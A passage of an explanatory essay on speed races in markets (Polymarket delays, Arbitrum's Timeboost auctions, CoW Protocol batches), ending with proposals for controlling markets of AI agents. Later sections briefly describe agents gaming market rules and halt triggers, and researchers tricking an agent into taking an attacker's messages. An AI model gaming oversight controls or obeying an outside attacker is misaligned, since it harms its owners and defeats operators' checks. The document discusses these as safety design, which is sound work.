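Polymarket's delays have changed several times. In the first half of 2026, traders noticed that a 500-millisecond delay on accepting offers had disappeared without an announcement, according to an article reposted by MEXC. By June there was a 250-millisecond delay, but traders could send an order, watch the price of bitcoin during the delay and cancel if it moved against them. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that Polymarket stopped accepting these cancellations on 5 June.

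Polymarket cut the delay to 50 milliseconds on 17 August and raised it to 150 on 4 September. It had announced no further change by mid-November, according to its *Predictions Changelog* (2026). The increase after 18 days might mean that 50 milliseconds gave market makers too little protection, but the company did not explain either decision. Polymarket can change its rules freely, but traders can place similar bets on its rival Kalshi.

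A bet's outcome also depended on a single bitcoin price at the end of the contract, so someone with a large bet had a reason to buy bitcoin in the last seconds to push the price past the level needed to win. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that abnormal trading largely disappeared when the contracts lasted 15 minutes instead of five. The Stanford researchers also proposed settling bets on an average price.

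Polymarket adopted averages in August, and its five-minute markets now use the average price over the last 60 seconds. If a trader pushes the price up by $60 for one second, the average rises by only $1. Averaging makes the last second much less valuable without delaying any orders.

### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many exchanges on blockchains set their prices by formula, so an outdated price stays in place until somebody trades against it. Bots race to make that trade, and whoever puts the transactions in order decides which bot gets it.

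Arbitrum, which processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, seems a good place to slow such a race because a single computer, the sequencer, receives all the transactions and decides their order. The sequencer used to process them strictly in order of arrival, so bots competed by reacting faster and by flooding it with attempts, many of which failed.

In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which delays ordinary transactions by 200 milliseconds. Each minute, one bidder can skip the delay by winning an auction that closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or a minimum of 0.001 ether (about $3) if nobody else bids.

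Suppose a price then changes on another exchange. An ordinary bot's transaction reaches the sequencer after 5 milliseconds but has to wait until 205 milliseconds have passed. The auction winner's transaction can arrive after 150 milliseconds and still go first, so the winner could in principle use most of its head start to check its transactions.

Bidders have to guess what a head start will be worth over the next minute, which is hard because its value depends on sudden price changes. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) found in *TimeBoost* that bids poorly predicted profits in the minute being auctioned, but followed longer trends much better.

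The auctions also became highly concentrated. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, analysed 494,608 auctions held up to April 2026. Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a reseller, Kairos, won 99.74% of them. The trading firms paid about 2,090 ether for the fast lane and made an estimated 4,900 ether from arbitrage in it, so they kept more than half of the gain.

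The evidence on failed transactions is mixed. Failures fell from 13.8% of all transactions before Timeboost to 12.6% afterwards, when the rate was about 11.8% for ordinary transactions but 30% in the fast lane. Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost moved the wasteful attempts into the fast lane instead of eliminating them. The overall fall suggests some improvement, and another study found that spam decreased. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the possibility that other changes in the market caused the difference.

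Resale brought competition back into the lane. Kairos buys the head start and sells access to several firms, which may compete with one another to exploit the same outdated price. In one case, four of the six transactions Kairos submitted failed, although all six succeeded when the researchers tested each one separately at the front of the queue.

In February 2026 Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began buying access through Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) found in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* that the price paid fell from 62.7% of the highest bid to 14.8%, while arbitrage profits stayed broadly similar. Arbitrum raised the minimum price to 0.0075 ether, but restored the old minimum after only 194 of the roughly 10,000 auctions over the following week attracted a bid.

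Öz and colleagues, one of whom works for Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, think weaker competition best explains the fall. They do not claim the firms agreed to hold down their bids. Even with one gate and one clock, an auction for speed works poorly when only two bidders matter and both can buy from the same reseller.

Timeboost earned Arbitrum about $7.1 million in its first year. Society gained if firms would otherwise have spent that money on faster equipment, but none of these studies measured the firms' equipment spending. Wintermute and Selini still need to react quickly when they use Kairos, and everyone outside the fast lane still competes to arrive first.

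### Batches on CoW Protocol

CoW Protocol, a trading service on Ethereum and other blockchains, collects customers' orders into batches. This protects customers from a bot that sees a buy order, buys first and then sells to the customer at a higher price.

Specialised firms called solvers compete to fill the orders. *Hybrid Genetic Algorithm for Optimal User Order Routing* (2025) explains that the solver offering customers the best overall result wins, and that solvers typically have up to two seconds to find it. A solver that finishes after 1.9 seconds can therefore beat one that finishes after 0.1 seconds if it offers better prices. It can use the extra time to test whether its solution will work.

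Solvers still have power over customers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how traders profit from the sequence of transactions, points out that solvers choose which orders to include. Someone who can add an order at the last moment can estimate the batch's price and join only if it is profitable. The advantage then goes to whoever acts last rather than first, so batches need a trusted deadline as well as a common price.

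The competition may also favour large firms. Until May 2025, one solver won each batch, but several can now win different parts of it. Since December 2025, the maximum reward has depended on the fees the winning solution earns. *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (2026) predicts that this change will help solvers with enough capital to handle large orders. CoW makes being first less valuable, but a new solver may still find it hard to compete.

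### Proposals for markets of AI agents

Several researchers want similar limits on speed in markets where AI agents trade with one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive, so that less careful ones win their business. They want agents to trade inside a controlled market, where the operator can reward safe behaviour and limit what reaches the outside world.

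Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic halts that start with milder measures. If agents suddenly started trading much more often, the operator could first raise the cost of each transaction or limit the fastest agents, and pause the whole market only if that failed. A small tax on every interaction would discourage agents from sending thousands of requests, though they acknowledge it has drawbacks. The tax would do little to slow an agent that wins a valuable prize with one fast request, because that agent pays it only once.

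*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists compulsory delays among the possible controls. It describes an insurance or energy market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and a crowd of shopping agents switches to it. The seller then raises its price in response, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, where the same thing happens. A delay between an agent's decision and its purchase would give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond.

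Delaying every agent by the same amount might only postpone the surge, because all the purchases would still arrive together. The delay would help if sellers could see the orders coming, or if agents could reconsider when prices changed. Reid and colleagues also propose automatic halts. For halts that protect a shared resource, they recommend keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't game them.

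*Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) considers batch auctions, which would make agents compete on price rather than speed. It also warns that agents may learn which behaviour a market rewards and delay, race or withdraw their offers accordingly. All of these ideas are still proposals, without results from a working market of AI agents.

### What could go wrong

Delays have a drawback when quick action is useful in itself. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of market design, identifies slower price discovery as the drawback of batching. An hour's wait does little harm when an agent is buying concert tickets, since someone will get the seat anyway, but it could cause a blackout when an agent is managing a power grid. Delays are therefore most attractive where speed mainly determines who gets something.

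Agents might also move to a faster venue, as well-informed investors do in Brolley and Cimon's (2018) model of speed bumps. The evidence from Eurex did not fit that model, but AI agents may find it easier to move than stock traders do. An agent with general internet access could buy from a website in another country as easily as from a local one.

An outsider might also lead an agent away from the marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which security researchers tricked an agent into opening a new chat connection and taking messages from an attacker. A marketplace that delays its agents therefore has to stop them from doing business outside it. No operator can do this for everyone on the open internet, and no single operator can stop a chain of failures that spreads through shared services.

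The race may also shift elsewhere. If a market limits each agent to one request a minute, someone can create 1,000 agents. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation that traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 human owners. Longer delays could also increase the demand for speed, as they can in the model in *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021).

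Partial coverage is a particular problem for checks meant to prevent a crash. In the simulated stock market described earlier, Wang and Saxena added a check that stopped agents from acting on news until another source confirmed it. The check prevented crashes after a fake headline when it covered every agent, but when it left out a random quarter of 800 agents, the market still crashed in 80% to 100% of runs. A voluntary rule that most companies follow might therefore do little good.

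An automatic halt and fixed loss limits prevented the crashes even when the news check missed half of 400 agents. A loss limit that makes an agent sell can add to a crash, so Wang and Saxena recommend limits that make the agent stop trading instead.

### Common checks and liability

Some races need a different remedy. If everyone passes through the same gate, its operator can run a check on every request without slowing one competitor more than another. If they don't, a law can make companies pay for the harm their agents cause. The best choice depends on what makes the race dangerous:

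| Situation | Example | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals compete for one prize at one gate | Agents buying scarce tickets | A delay or batch, with limits on multiple identities |
| One action can do serious harm by itself | An agent orders 10,000 items instead of 10 | The same check on every request at the gate |
| Rivals use many gates, and victims can trace the harm | Shopping agents that use many websites | Liability for the company responsible |
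| Many harmless actions become dangerous together | Agents all selling the same share | An automatic halt that covers nearly every agent |

Sellers can apply the same check to every buyer and still let speed decide who wins. A ticket seller could take a few milliseconds to reject any purchase above the spending limit set by an agent's owner, then sell to the first valid buyer. But the seller sees only its own orders, so it can't tell whether the agent has already spent the owner's money elsewhere.

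Liability doesn't require a common gate. It raises the share of the loss that the company bears in the condition for dropping a check, and the company can decide which checks are worth the delay. Liability works poorly if the company can't pay, like the trading firm that went bankrupt in the earlier example.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this. An agent's owner could put down a deposit before the agent accepts risky work, and lose it if the agent behaves maliciously or negligently. The owner could also buy insurance at a price that reflects the risk. Insurance has a further advantage when accidents are rare, because a company that drops a check would pay a higher premium straight away instead of going years without noticing the danger. But the insurer would need a way to tell whether the check was still running.

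When many agents cause harm together, as when thousands of ordinary sales add up to a crash, even a well-insured company may escape responsibility. Reid and colleagues point out that victims may then have no decisive contributor to hold responsible.
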